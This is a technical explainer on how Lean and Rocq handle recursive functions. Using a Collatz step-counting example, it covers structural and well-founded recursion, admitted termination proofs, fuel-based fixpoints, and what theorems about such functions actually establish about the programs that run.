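# Partial, well-founded and fuel-bounded recursion in Lean and Rocq: what theorems about such functions establish

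## Recursion in a logic of total functions

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs in which a person writes definitions, states theorems about them and builds proofs that the computer checks. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, grew out of French research on type theory in the 1980s. Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians use both systems to check proofs, and programmers use them to write software and prove that it does what it should. The second use is possible because both systems are also functional programming languages. For example, a user can write a function that sorts a list, prove in the same file that its output is always in order, and run the function.

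Unlike most programming languages, Lean and Rocq restrict how a function can call itself, because their logic contains only total functions, meaning functions that have a value, in the logic, for every input of their type. This restriction is awkward in practice because an interpreter has to loop whenever the program it interprets loops, and many search procedures have stopped on every input tried but have not been proved to always stop. Both systems therefore offer several ways to write such functions, and a theorem about the function can establish a great deal or very little depending on which way the programmer chose.

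### The kernel and the program that runs

Lean and Rocq each have a kernel, the small part of the system that checks every definition and proof. Instead of writing a proof out in full, users usually give commands called tactics ("argue by induction on n", for example), which assemble a proof term, an expression in the system's core language. The Rocq manual explains that a theorem statement is a type in this language and a proof of it is a term of that type, so checking a proof amounts to type checking. The Lean Language Reference describes the same arrangement and notes that a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

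The kernel can compute with definitions, but it does so to check them, and often slowly. Other components run programs, and these differ between Lean and Rocq.

Lean's compiler translates functions to C and then to native code. According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in the Lean Language Reference, the compiler and the kernel receive different versions of a function. The elaborator, which turns source text into the core language, first produces a version that keeps the recursive calls, and the compiler gets this version unchanged. For the kernel, the elaborator makes a second version that replaces the recursion with constructions the logic allows. One reason for the split is that compiled code needs predictable performance, and the second version can perform quite differently from the code the programmer wrote. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in the abstract of the talk *Recursive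 Definitions in Lean* (2025) that the rewriting affects compiled code "not at all".

A Lean theorem is about the kernel's version of a function, while the program that runs comes from the compiler's version. For ordinary functions, Lean automatically proves that the kernel's version satisfies the equations in the source text, so anyone who trusts the compiler can apply the theorem to the program.

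The usual way to run a Rocq program is extraction, which translates Rocq functions into OCaml, Haskell or Scheme and removes the parts that matter only to the logic. The Rocq manual illustrates this with division. In Rocq, the function takes a divisor b, a proof that b > 0 and a number a, and returns the quotient and remainder with a proof that they are correct. The extracted OCaml function takes only the two numbers and returns only the quotient and remainder, which are 11 and 8 when 173 is divided by 15.

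An OCaml programmer can still call the extracted function with a divisor of 0. If the divisor is no larger than what is left of a, the code subtracts it and calls itself on the difference. A divisor of 0 always passes this test, and subtracting it changes nothing, so the function calls itself forever on the same arguments. The Rocq theorem remains true because it covers only positive divisors, but extraction removed the argument that enforced this condition.

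### Why a loop would prove anything

Lean and Rocq require functions in their logic to be total because a user could prove any statement, including false ones, if the systems accepted every recursive definition.

A type checker checks the body of a recursive function under the assumption that the function has its declared type. A definition such as `loop : T := loop` therefore passes for every type T. In an ordinary language this does little harm, even if T has no values, because the call never returns and no later code receives its result. In a proof assistant, however, the kernel accepts a proof because of its type, without running it, so `loop` would count as a proof of any proposition.

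The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* gives two forms of the problem. General recursion would permit circular proofs, in which a proposition P holds because P holds, and it would let a programmer give an infinite loop the type `Empty`, which has no elements. In Lean, anything follows from an element of `Empty`, because a proof by cases must cover every way of building the element and there are none. This rule is harmless as long as nobody can produce such an element, but the loop would count as one, so any proposition could be proved.

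Rocq users can watch this happen, because Rocq lets them switch off its termination check for a single definition. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, do so in two lines:

```
#[bypass_check(guard)]
Fixpoint boom (n : nat) : False := boom n.
```

`False` is the proposition with no proof. After this definition, the term `boom 0` has type `False`, and every other proposition follows from it.

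One possible repair is to allow loops only where the return type is inhabited, meaning that someone has shown it to have at least one element. The natural numbers are inhabited by 0 and lists by the empty list, but `Empty` and `False` are not inhabited. A loop whose return type is inhabited yields no new kind of element, so neither of the tricks above works.

An inhabited return type is not quite enough to keep the logic consistent. Suppose Lean accepted a function f from natural numbers to natural numbers defined by f(n) = 1 + f(n), and treated the definition as a true equation. The return type is inhabited, but f(n) would be a natural number equal to its own successor, and subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. A safe treatment of recursion must therefore either ensure that the equation has a solution or keep the equation out of the logic. Lean's `partial` keyword does the latter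 by giving the kernel an opaque constant, which is a name with a type and a value that the kernel never unfolds.

### Structural recursion

The simplest way to guarantee a solution is structural recursion, in which every recursive call is on a strictly smaller piece of the argument. A natural number in these systems is either zero or the successor of another natural number. It contains only finitely many successors, so a function that removes at least one before each recursive call cannot keep calling itself forever. The same is true for lists, whose smaller pieces are their tails, and for trees.

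The Lean manual's example is a function that lists the numbers below n in descending order, so that `countdown 3` is [2, 1, 0]. With a variable renamed, it reads:

```
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0     => []
  | m + 1 => m :: countdown m
```

The `match` takes n apart. In the second case n is the successor of m, so m is a piece of n, and Lean accepts the call on m. The manual then writes the same function with a test and a subtraction:

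```
def countdown' (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  if n == 0 then []
  else
    let m := n - 1
    m :: countdown' m
```

Lean rejects this definition, although the function computes the same lists. Here m is the result of a subtraction, and nothing in the form of the definition makes that result a piece of n. Whether the function stops depends on facts about subtraction and the equality test, which the rules for structural recursion ignore. The Lean Language Reference describes these rules as "fundamentally syntactic in nature".

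When structural recursion fails, Lean looks for a measure, a quantity computed from the arguments that gets smaller at each call. For `countdown'` it has to show that n − 1 < n. This is false for n = 0, since subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so the proof needs the fact that n is not 0 in the `else` branch. If the test is written `n == 0`, that fact is available only as a statement about a Boolean result, which Lean's automation fails to use. If the test is written `n = 0`, the fact is available as a proposition, the automation finds the proof, and Lean accepts the function. The error message in the first case means only that Lean found no termination proof, so the function may still terminate.

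Lean and Rocq enforce structural recursion in different places. Lean's core language has no recursive definitions, and its kernel has no termination checker. Instead, each inductive type has a built-in function called a recursor. The recursor for the natural numbers builds a result for n + 1 from a result for n, starting from a given result for 0. The elaborator has to rewrite `countdown` to use this recursor, and the Lean Language Reference treats a successful rewriting as the proof of termination, because everything built from recursors terminates.

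Rocq's core language does have recursive definitions, and a guard checker in the kernel checks each one to confirm that some argument gets structurally smaller. Tan and Forster count it as an advantage that extraction then yields more natural OCaml code. However, this makes the kernel more complicated, and their examples show that the guard checker can be as sensitive as Lean's elaborator to how a definition is written. Their division function `div` subtracts the divisor from the predecessor of m and calls itself on the difference. Before accepting that call, the guard checker inspects the code of the subtraction function. If the branch for "zero minus anything" returns the literal 0, Rocq rejects `div`, since a literal 0 is not a piece of m. If the branch returns the subtraction's first argument, which is 0 in that branch anyway, Rocq accepts `div`.

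### Two kinds of equality

Most proofs about a recursive function defined in the logic begin by replacing a call with the function's body. The unfolding equation, a theorem that equates the function with its body, permits this replacement. How easily it can be used depends on whether the two sides are definitionally equal or only propositionally equal.

Two terms are definitionally equal if the kernel can confirm that they are equal by computing, without a proof. For example, `countdown 3` and `[2, 1, 0]` are definitionally equal because the kernel unfolds the function until the two sides match. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, lists the test for definitional equality among the core operations of type checking, along with reduction, which simplifies a term by running it. Propositional equality is stated as a theorem and needs a proof.

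Addition in Rocq is a small example of the difference. It is defined by recursion on its first argument, and Rocq unfolds a recursive function only when the decreasing argument starts with a constructor, which here means zero or successor. The kernel can therefore simplify 0 + n to n, but in n + 0 the first argument is a variable, and the Rocq manual shows that a request to simplify this expression leaves it unchanged. The equation n + 0 = n is still true for every n, but it takes a short proof by induction.

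When the recursion is structural, as in `countdown`, the defining equations hold definitionally. Lean's other methods of accepting a recursive function often give only propositional equations, and `partial` gives none. Without an unfolding equation, a user can prove only statements that would hold for any function of the same type, and nothing that depends on what the code does.

### Counting Collatz steps

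A single example will serve to compare the methods. Take a natural number n. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, replace it with 3n + 1. Call the result next(n), and count how many times the rule must be applied before the number reaches 1. In Lean, the natural way to write this is:

```
def next (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1 then 0 else 1 + steps (next n)
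```

Starting from 6, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so `steps 6` should be 8. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Starting from 0, it never reaches 1, because zero is even and half of zero is zero. The program would call itself on 0 until it ran out of stack space.

Lean and Rocq both reject the definition as it stands. The argument of the recursive call is not a piece of n, and it is often larger than n, as when 3 goes to 10. Nor is there a cleverer termination proof to be had at present. The claim that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 is the Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937. Computer searches have confirmed it for every starting value up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done by AI agents and checked in Lean, lists the full conjecture as open.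 It does so next to a manuscript of September 2026, credited to Lech Mazur, with a much weaker claim, that some fixed fraction of starting values reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. (For 27 that would allow 34 steps, so 27 is not one of them.)

The unfolding equation for `steps` is therefore a strong claim. At n = 0 it reads steps(0) = 1 + steps(0), which is the impossible equation met earlier. No function into the natural numbers satisfies it. For positive n the matter is more interesting. Suppose that some total function satisfied the equation at every positive n, and that some positive n never reached 1. Applying the equation k times would give

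steps(n) = k + steps(nextᵏ(n)),

where nextᵏ(n) is the result of applying the rule k times. So steps(n) would be at least k, for every k, and no natural number is that large. A total function that satisfies the equation on the positive integers therefore exists only if the Collatz conjecture is true. (If the conjecture is true, the function exists, since one can simply count the steps.) A proof assistant that accepted `steps` together with its equation for all positive n would have accepted the conjecture along with it.

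Partial correctness means that any result a function returns is right, but the function may not return one. Total correctness also requires the function to always return a result. For `steps`, a result k is right if nextᵏ(n) = 1 and no smaller number of applications of `next` to n gives 1.

Partial correctness of `steps` is easy to prove on paper. The program returns 0 only when n is 1. Otherwise it returns one more than the result for next(n), which is right for n if the result for next(n) is right. The argument covers every input, including 0, where the program never returns and partial correctness holds vacuously. Total correctness over the natural numbers is false because `steps` does not terminate on 0, and over the positive integers it is the Collatz conjecture.

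This distinction is harder to express inside Lean or Rocq. In the logic, a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has a value at 0 whatever the program does there, so the condition "if `steps 0` returns a result" has no obvious translation. Programmers can change the return type to allow "no result", or restrict the inputs to those with a termination proof. They can also add fuel, an extra number argument that decreases at each recursive call and stops the function at zero. Each of these options changes the function that the theorem is about.

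We ask the same two questions about every version of `steps` from here on. The first is what a theorem about the function implies for n = 1, where the answer is immediate, for n = 27, where it takes 111 steps to find, and for n = 0, where there is none. The second is what the theorem implies about the program that actually runs.

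## Well-founded recursion in Lean

Lean accepted the second version of `countdown'` because it found a proof that n − 1 is smaller than n. This method is called well-founded recursion. It works for any measure that cannot decrease forever, and programmers can write the proof themselves when Lean's automation fails.

### Well-founded relations and accessible elements

A relation ≺ is well-founded if it has no infinite descending chain x₀ ≻ x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … The usual order on the natural numbers is well-founded, since a chain that starts at n can go down at most n times. The usual order on the integers is not, because 0 > −1 > −2 > … goes on forever. A recursive function must terminate if every recursive call has a smaller argument under a well-founded relation, because infinite recursion would produce an infinite descending chain.

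Lean's kernel supports recursion only through recursors, so Lean needs an inductive object to recurse on. The predicate `Acc`, short for "accessible", provides one. An element x is accessible if every y ≺ x is accessible, so proofs of accessibility are built from the bottom up. In the natural numbers ordered by <, nothing is below 0, so 0 is accessible. Only 0 is below 1, so 1 is accessible too, and the same reasoning reaches every natural number. No integer is accessible under <, because a proof for 0 would have to contain a proof for −1, which would have to contain a proof for −2, and so on without end. Lean's `WellFounded` states that every element of the type is accessible.

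A proof that x is accessible contains a proof that each y below x is accessible, much as a list contains its tail. A function can therefore recurse structurally on the accessibility proof even when its ordinary argument does not get structurally smaller.

Programmers seldom use `Acc` directly, because the type of the measure usually determines the relation. Lean compares natural numbers by <, pairs lexicographically, and values of other inductive types by a size that it computes automatically. The Lean Language Reference states that function types have a default size of 0. If the measure is a function, Lean therefore generates the goal 0 < 0, which cannot be proved.

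### From the source text to the unfolding equation

The Fibonacci function, adapted here from an example in the manual, shows what the programmer writes:

```
def fib (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < 2 then 1 else fib (n - 2) + fib (n - 1)
termination_by n
decreasing_by all_goals omega
```

The `termination_by` clause names the measure, here n itself. For each recursive call, Lean produces a termination obligation, which states that the measure of the call's arguments is smaller than the measure of the function's parameters. `fib` has two recursive calls, so there are two obligations, n − 1 < n and n − 2 < n. Both are false at n = 0, like the obligation for `countdown'`, but the proof of each can use the facts that hold at the call. Both calls are in the `else` branch, so these facts include that n is not less than 2.

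The `decreasing_by` clause contains the proof. Here it applies `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, to both goals. Without this clause, Lean runs a default tactic that tries `omega` along with some facts about the sizes of lists and arrays.

Lean then has to build a function without recursive calls for the kernel. Division by repeated subtraction, also adapted from the manual, has only one recursive call, so it shows this step more clearly:

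```
def div (n : Nat) (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if k = 0 then 0
  else if n < k then 0
  else 1 + div (n - k) k
termination_by n
```

The obligation is n − k < n, and the two tests that failed on the way to the call supply the facts that k ≠ 0 and k ≤ n. Lean turns the body into a function F with an extra parameter r, which stands for the recursive call:

```
fun n r =>
  if k = 0 then 0
  else if n < k then 0
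  else 1 + r (n - k) proof
```

The parameter r takes two arguments, a number y and a proof that y < n. The word `proof` marks where Lean inserts the proof of the obligation. Without it, the call to r would not type-check, so the type of F rules out a call on anything that is not smaller. Lean passes F to `WellFounded.fix`, a library function that supplies r by recursion on the accessibility proof. (If several arguments vary, Lean first packs them into one.)

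The library also contains a theorem called `WellFounded.fix_eq`. Leaving out the well-foundedness proof, it reads

fix F x = F x (fun y _ => fix F y).

The fixpoint at x equals the body at x with the fixpoint in place of the recursive call. Substituting the F above and writing `div` for the fixpoint gives the source definition as an equation. Lean automatically proves this unfolding equation, which users rewrite with.

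Some functions need a measure with more than one part. The standard example is the Ackermann function:

```
def ack : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     k     => k + 1
  | m + 1, 0     => ack m 1
  | m + 1, k + 1 => ack m (ack (m + 1) k)
termination_by m k => (m, k)
```

Neither argument decreases at every call, but the pair decreases in lexicographic order, which compares the first components and looks at the second only if the first are equal. The call `ack m 1` lowers the first component. The inner call `ack (m + 1) k` keeps the first and lowers the second. The outer call lowers the first, so its second component can be any size.

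That last point matters because the second component is the result of a recursive call. Lean has not yet defined `ack` when it checks the obligation, so the goal contains an unknown function in its place. A termination proof cannot use facts about what the function returns unless the programmer encodes them in the return type.

The default tactic also fails to prove some true obligations. For example, the manual changes the inner call's first argument to m / 2 + 1. This is at most m + 1, and the second component still decreases, so the pair decreases. But the tactic moves on to the second component only if the first components are definitionally equal. Since they are not, it tries to prove m / 2 + 1 < m + 1, which is false at m = 0, and reports that it failed on that goal. The proof can be completed by hand with a lemma that requires only ≤ in the first component.

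If the programmer names no measure, Lean searches for one. It tries the sizes of the parameters and differences such as j − i when i < j holds at the call, and it combines these into tuples. For a binary search between positions i and j, it finds (j, j − i). The first component is redundant because j − i alone gets smaller at both recursive calls, but Lean accepts any measure that works.

### Guards that change the function

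The test for k = 0 in `div` makes the recursion terminate. Without it, `div n 0` would call `div (n - 0) 0`, which has the same arguments, and the obligation n − k < n would be false. With the test, Lean accepts the definition. The test also defines division by zero as 0, though Lean would have accepted another value, such as 17.

The chosen value becomes part of every theorem about the function. For example, div n k × k ≤ n holds for all n and k. At k = 0 this reduces to 0 ≤ n, which is true but has nothing to do with division. The matching upper bound, n < (div n k + 1) × k, is false at k = 0, so it needs k ≠ 0 as a hypothesis. A reader who sees only the first theorem, with no condition on k, could easily conclude that div gives a meaningful answer for division by zero.

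When the divisor is 0, the compiled `div` performs the test and returns 0, whereas the extracted Rocq division in the previous section loops. The theorem agrees with the program's behavior, though the programmer may have intended something else.

A guard can do much more damage than this. There is a general trick for getting any function past the termination check, which is to test at run time whether the measure gets smaller and stop if it does not. Applied to the Collatz function, it gives:

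```
def stepsDown (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if next n < n then 1 + stepsDown (next n) else 0
termination_by n
```

The obligation is next(n) < n, which the test supplies, so the proof is immediate. But every odd number greater than 1 goes up at its first step, so the function stops there. For positive n, `stepsDown` computes how many times n can be halved before it becomes odd. It returns 0 for n = 27, where the Collatz count is 111, and 1 for n = 6, where the count is 8. It also returns 0 for n = 1, which is correct, and for n = 0, which has no correct answer. Theorems about `stepsDown` are true of the program that runs, but they are about powers of two, and neither the function's name nor its termination proof shows this.

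### What an admitted obligation costs

Programmers who want the original function can leave the proof out with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of any proposition:

```
def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1 then 0 else 1 + steps (next n)
termination_by n
decreasing_by sorry
```

Lean accepts this with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. The definition assumes the proof obligation, that next(n) < n whenever n ≠ 1, rather than just the termination of `steps`. At n = 3 the obligation is 10 < 3, and at n = 0 it is 0 < 0, both of which are false.

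Lean treats the definition like any other from then on and proves the unfolding equation from `fix_eq`. Since next(0) = 0, the equation at 0 reads

steps 0 = 1 + steps 0.

This is the impossible equation from the previous section, so `False` follows from it, and so does every other proposition. For example, we can now prove both `steps 27 = 111` and `steps 27 = 5`. Stating theorems only for positive `n` does not help, because their proofs can still use the equation at 0. A theorem that depends on this equation therefore establishes nothing, even if it claims only partial correctness.

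Changing the test to n ≤ 1 removes the contradiction at 0. The equation for positive n remains, and as the previous section showed, a total function can satisfy it only if the Collatz conjecture is true. The file would then appear to prove the conjecture, but the axiom listing of the final theorem would include `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

None of this affects the compiled program, which still returns 111 for 27 and runs out of stack space on 0. Testing it on positive inputs would not reveal that the theorems about it are worthless.

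Lean 4.27.0 added `WellFounded.extrinsicFix`, which builds a function that runs without a termination proof (Lean, 2026). Users have to supply the proof only if they want to verify what the function does. Lean's library uses this for iterators, so a program can collect an iterator's output in a list without a proof that the iterator is finite. `extrinsicFix` is a better way to postpone a termination proof than `sorry` because it does not put a false assumption into the logic.

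### Why these functions do not compute by definition

The unfolding equation of a well-founded function is a theorem because its two sides are usually not definitionally equal. The manual gives the example `div n 0 = 0`. The tactic `rfl`, which proves an equation by having Lean compute both sides, fails here even though `div` first tests whether the divisor is 0. Rewriting with `fix_eq` proves the equation.

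The reason is that `WellFounded.fix` recurses on the accessibility proof, so the kernel has to simplify that proof until it exposes its constructor before it can go from one call to the next. Tactics generate most of these proofs and aren't designed to make them compute well. Hernández (2025) encountered this problem before Lean changed its behaviour, and described it in *Reducibility and decreasing_by*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. She had used well-founded recursion to define a procedure for deciding a trivial relation on pairs of numbers. The tactic `decide`, which proves a statement by having Lean evaluate such a procedure, succeeded when the termination proof was complete but failed when she replaced it with `sorry`. She had expected Lean to ignore the proof, but Breitner replied that only the compiler erases proofs, while the kernel has to reduce them and can get stuck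 on the axiom behind `sorry`.

Reducing a well-foundedness proof can be too slow even when the proof is complete. Lean 4.19.0, released in May 2025, made these proofs opaque by default, which reliably stops the kernel from computing with them. According to the release notes (Lean, 2025), such computation tended to be far too slow and regularly caused type-checking failures that were hard to debug. Programmers could opt out for a single function with the annotation `@[semireducible]`.

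The change broke existing proofs. Figueroa-Reid (2025), in *opaque recursion definitions break mergeSort decidability*, reported that `decide` could no longer prove that merge sort leaves the one-element list [1] unchanged. The statement could still be proved by rewriting with the unfolding equation first. In the same thread, Breitner advised using well-founded recursion only if you care about the existence of a function that meets its specification, and choosing another method if you want the kernel to compute with it.

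Mario Carneiro, who has studied Lean's type theory in detail, agreed that proofs should not matter to computation. But he thought Lean should never have implemented well-founded recursion by reducing proofs, and that discouraging people from using well-founded recursion was a poor remedy. He suggested building `WellFounded.fix` into the kernel with its own computation rule, perhaps only for expressions without variables. He also posted a construction of the fixpoint from the axiom of choice that does not compute in the kernel, and proved `fix_eq` for it. That seems to me the most useful fact in the exchange for anyone reading a theorem, because it shows that proofs by rewriting work just as well when the kernel cannot run the function.

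Breitner had proposed a different remedy for the common case in which the measure is a single natural number, and Lean adopted it in version 4.27.0 (pull request 7965). For these functions, Lean uses a fixpoint operator that recurses structurally on internal fuel, with the measure as the starting amount. Each recursive call uses one unit of fuel and, by the termination obligation, lowers the measure by at least one, so the fuel cannot run out before the function finishes. The fuel is hidden from the user and does not appear in the unfolding equation.

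The new operator changed which equations `rfl` can prove. Velleman (2026), in *Well-founded recursion on Nat*, gave the example of a function `mygcd a b`, which computes a greatest common divisor with b as the measure. In version 4.19, `rfl` had proved one step of the algorithm with variables in it:

mygcd a (n + 1) = mygcd (n + 1) (a % (n + 1)).

This fails in version 4.27, but Robin Arnez pointed out in reply that `rfl` now proves `mygcd 6765 10946 = 1`, which it previously could not do.

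For example, leaving aside a small offset, `mygcd 6 4` starts with 4 units of fuel, and one step turns it into a call on 4 and 2 with 3 units left. A fresh call `mygcd 4 2` starts with 2 units. Both calls return 2, so the kernel can evaluate them fully and confirm that they are equal. With variables in place of the numbers, neither call can finish, and the kernel has to compare two expressions with different amounts of fuel.

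A large starting amount of fuel adds little computation, because the kernel removes a unit only when evaluation reaches the next call. Arnez tried the 5,000th and 5,001st Fibonacci numbers, for which the starting fuel has more than a thousand digits, and the kernel took about 5,000 steps and roughly a second.

Well-founded definitions remain irreducible by default, so Lean does not unfold them when it compares terms, and programmers still have to add `@[semireducible]` to benefit from the new operator. Lean's own library lacked this attribute on the inner loop of `Fin.foldl` until version 4.33.0 in August 2026. Without it, `decide` could not prove that adding up the numbers from 0 to 7 with `Fin.foldl` gives 28, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

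The operator also covers only measures that are natural numbers, which excludes `ack`, whose measure is a pair. This restriction also excludes the binary search above if Lean infers the measure (j, j − i), but not if the programmer specifies a single number with `termination_by j - i`.

### Values, time and stack space

Once Lean has accepted a well-founded definition with complete proofs, the function's unfolding equation determines its value at every input. For example, if another function g satisfied the unfolding equation for `div` but differed from `div` somewhere, then for some divisor k there would be a smallest n at which `g n k` and `div n k` differ. If k = 0 or k > n, the equation gives 0 for both functions. Otherwise it gives 1 plus their values at n − k, which are equal because n − k is smaller than n. Both cases contradict the assumption that the functions differ at n. A programmer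 who writes a faster version of a function and proves that it satisfies the same equation has therefore shown that the two agree everywhere.

The termination proof puts no useful limit on how long the program takes. Computing `fib n` as written takes 2 × fib(n) − 1 calls, which is about 331 million for n = 40. For n = 100, a machine making a billion calls per second would need more than 36,000 years. The Ackermann function is worse. The value of `ack 4 2` is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, which has 19,729 digits, and the program can reach it only by adding 1 at a time. In the logic, `ack 4 2` still has a value, and theorems about it are true, but no computer will ever finish computing it with this program.

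The proof also doesn't cover memory or stack space. `div` adds 1 after each recursive call returns, so dividing a billion by 1 leaves a billion additions waiting on the stack. Junyan Xu ran into this problem later in Figueroa-Reid's thread, while rewriting a library function so that the kernel could compute with it. Lean accepted the new version as total, but a test program that used it to count the 1s in a number's binary form worked on 2²⁰⁷⁵ and overflowed the stack on 2²⁰⁷⁶. Changing one helper from `abbrev` to `def`, which affects how the compiler inlines it but not its value, moved the crash to 2⁴¹⁸⁶.

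A compiled program can loop forever even though its termination proof is complete. Before Lean states the proof obligations, it rewrites the function's body with theorems marked `wf_preprocess`, which is how the condition of an `if` becomes available to the proof. Users can mark their own theorems too, but the rewriting applies only to the version for the kernel. Suppose that `first a b` returns `a`, and a user marks the theorem `first a b = a`. If `f n` is defined as `first 0 (f n)`, the rewriting removes the recursive call and leaves nothing to prove. The compiled code may still evaluate `f n` before it calls `first`, and then it never returns. The manual therefore advises users to mark only theorems that also preserve how the program runs.

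## Well-founded recursion in Rocq

Rocq's guard checker accepts a recursive function only if some argument gets structurally smaller. Well-founded recursion satisfies this rule in the same way as in Lean, by recursion on the proof that the argument is accessible. Three commands, `Program Fixpoint`, `Function` and `Equations`, build this recursion for the programmer. They differ mainly in what else they generate, which determines how easy it is to prove theorems about the function.

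A base-2 logarithm, rounded down, will serve to compare them. It counts how many times a number can be halved before it reaches 1:

```
Fixpoint log2 (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 0
  | S (S p) => S (log2 (S (Nat.div2 p)))
  end.
```

`S` is Rocq's successor function, so the last case covers n = p + 2. `Nat.div2` halves a number, rounding down, and half of p + 2 is one more than half of p. For example, `log2 6` calls `log2 3`, which calls `log2 1`, and the result is 2. The value at 0 is a convention, like the value of division by zero in the previous section.

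Rocq rejects this definition because `S (Nat.div2 p)` is a newly built number, not a subterm of `n`. Division would be a less dependable example, since Tan and Forster made the guard checker accept it with a small change to subtraction. Pennings (2025) reports in *Well-founded recursion in Rocq* that Rocq also accepts Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors as structural if the code takes a remainder by `S b'` instead of `b`, because the remainder then simplifies to a subtraction.

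All three commands need a proof that `S (Nat.div2 p) < S (S p)`. We assume we have already proved this as a lemma called `half_lt`.

### Program Fixpoint

With `Program`, the programmer adds a measure and leaves the body alone:

```
Program Fixpoint log2 (n : nat) {measure n} : nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 0
  | S (S p) => S (log2 (S (Nat.div2 p)))
  end.
```

`Program` type-checks code with missing proofs and presents those proofs as obligations. Here the programmer has to show that the recursive call's argument is less than n, given that n = S (S p). Rocq's default tactic normally proves a further obligation, that the order on the measure is well-founded.

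A more informative return type produces more obligations. The Rocq manual defines a halving function that takes n and returns x with a proof that n is 2x or 2x + 1. The definition generates six obligations: the decrease of the recursive argument, the correctness of the result in each of two branches, two statements that 0 and 1 do not match the first pattern, and well-foundedness.

`Program Fixpoint` generates neither an unfolding equation nor an induction principle. Pennings wanted to prove that his version of Euclid's algorithm returns its first argument when the second is 0, which is the first line of the code. The simplification tactic could not unfold the function, so he had to use a library lemma, `fix_sub_eq`. He found little documentation for it beyond a Stack Overflow post.

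The lemma also requires the user to prove that if two candidates for the recursive call return equal results on every argument, the function's body gives the same result with either one. Lean's `fix_eq` has no such condition because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal. Rocq does not, so its kernel cannot establish by itself that a recursive call carrying a piece of the old accessibility proof has the same value as a fresh call carrying a new proof.

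Function extensionality, the axiom that functions with equal values everywhere are equal, would imply the condition for every body. Pennings therefore criticizes `Program Fixpoint` for depending on an axiom, as does Leroy in *Well-founded recursion done right*. But Pennings's proof establishes the condition by cases, without the axiom. When the second argument is 0, the body ignores the recursive function, and otherwise it applies that function to one argument. The same reasoning works for `log2`.

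The problem is more serious for `Fix`, the standard library's basic combinator for well-founded recursion. Leroy notes that if a function of several arguments recurses on one of them and returns a function of the rest, the condition cannot be proved without the axiom. A lemma in Debian's *well_founded.v* avoids this by unfolding `Fix` up to a relation the user chooses, which can be weaker than equality.

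### Function

`Function` takes the same body. This version names the order itself, so the programmer has to prove that it is well-founded:

```
Function log2 (n : nat) {wf lt n} : nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 0
  | S (S p) => S (log2 (S (Nat.div2 p)))
  end.
Proof.
  - intros. apply half_lt.
  - apply lt_wf.
Defined.
```

Here `lt` is the usual order on the natural numbers, and `lt_wf` is the library's proof that it is well-founded. If the definition used a measure instead of `wf`, the only remaining proof would be that the measure decreases.

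Once the user has proved the obligations, `Function` generates the unfolding equation as a theorem, `log2_equation`, and an induction principle that follows the function's recursive calls. To prove a property of `log2 n` for every n, the user proves it for 0 and 1, and then for p + 2 on the assumption that it holds for the argument of the recursive call. Ordinary induction would provide an assumption about p + 1, which is generally not that argument.

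The third product is the function's graph, an inductive relation `R_log2` between inputs and outputs. It relates both 0 and 1 to 0, and it relates p + 2 to v + 1 whenever it relates the recursive call's argument to v. Two more lemmas establish that `R_log2 n v` holds exactly when `log2 n = v`. According to the Rocq manual, the construction comes from work by Yves Bertot and Antonia Balaa and a 2006 paper by Gilles Barthe, Julien Forest, David Pichardie and Vlad Rusu.

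`Function` requires the body to be a tree of `match` expressions with function applications only at the ends of the branches. The body also cannot pass the function being defined to another function, as in `List.map f children`, which is the natural way to recurse over a tree whose nodes hold lists of subtrees. Mutually recursive functions must be structurally recursive. The manual now labels `Function` "legacy functionality" and recommends Equations for new code. The developers have no plans to remove `Function` yet, because the two tools generate different induction principles and old proofs can be hard to port.

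### Equations

Equations is a separate plugin, distributed with the Rocq Platform, in which programmers write a function as a list of clauses:

```
Equations? log2 (n : nat) : nat by wf n lt :=
  log2 0 := 0;
  log2 1 := 0;
  log2 (S (S p)) := S (log2 (S (Nat.div2 p))).
Proof. apply half_lt. Qed.
```

Equations looks up the proof that `lt` is well-founded in a database, so it remains only to prove that the recursive calls decrease. The question mark in `Equations?` opens a proof for any obligation that the automation cannot finish. Programmers can also register their own relations or use lexicographic orders. With a lexicographic order, Equations proves all the obligations for the Ackermann function automatically.

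Equations proves each clause as a separate theorem and generates a graph and an induction principle like those of `Function`. The tactic `funelim` applies the induction principle, so users do not have to set up a well-founded induction. *Equations Reloaded* (Sozeau and Mangin, 2019) explains that the plugin translates clauses into ordinary Rocq terms and does not change the kernel. The generated theorems let users reason about the function without dealing with the recursion on the accessibility proof, and confirm that the translation preserved the meaning of the clauses.

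Coq's tutorial *Well-founded Recursion using Equations* warns that `funelim` runs forever on the Ackermann function, although applying the generated induction principle directly still works. Another difficulty arises when termination depends on the result of a test. In the tutorial's example, `f a` returns either nothing or an element p smaller than a, and the recursive call is on p. Matching on `f a` discards the fact that p came from `f a`, which makes the obligation p < a unprovable. Matching on `f a` paired with a proof of where it came from preserves that fact.

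### Qed, Defined and extraction

A Rocq proof ends with either `Qed`, which makes it opaque, or `Defined`, which lets the kernel unfold it. The choice makes no difference for most theorems, but it can determine whether Rocq can evaluate a well-founded function because, as in Lean, the kernel has to reduce the accessibility proof.

Pennings's greatest common divisor example, defined with `Function`, evaluates to 6 when the obligations end with `Defined`, but not when they end with `Qed`. With Equations, it evaluates to 6 even when the proof of the decrease is opaque.

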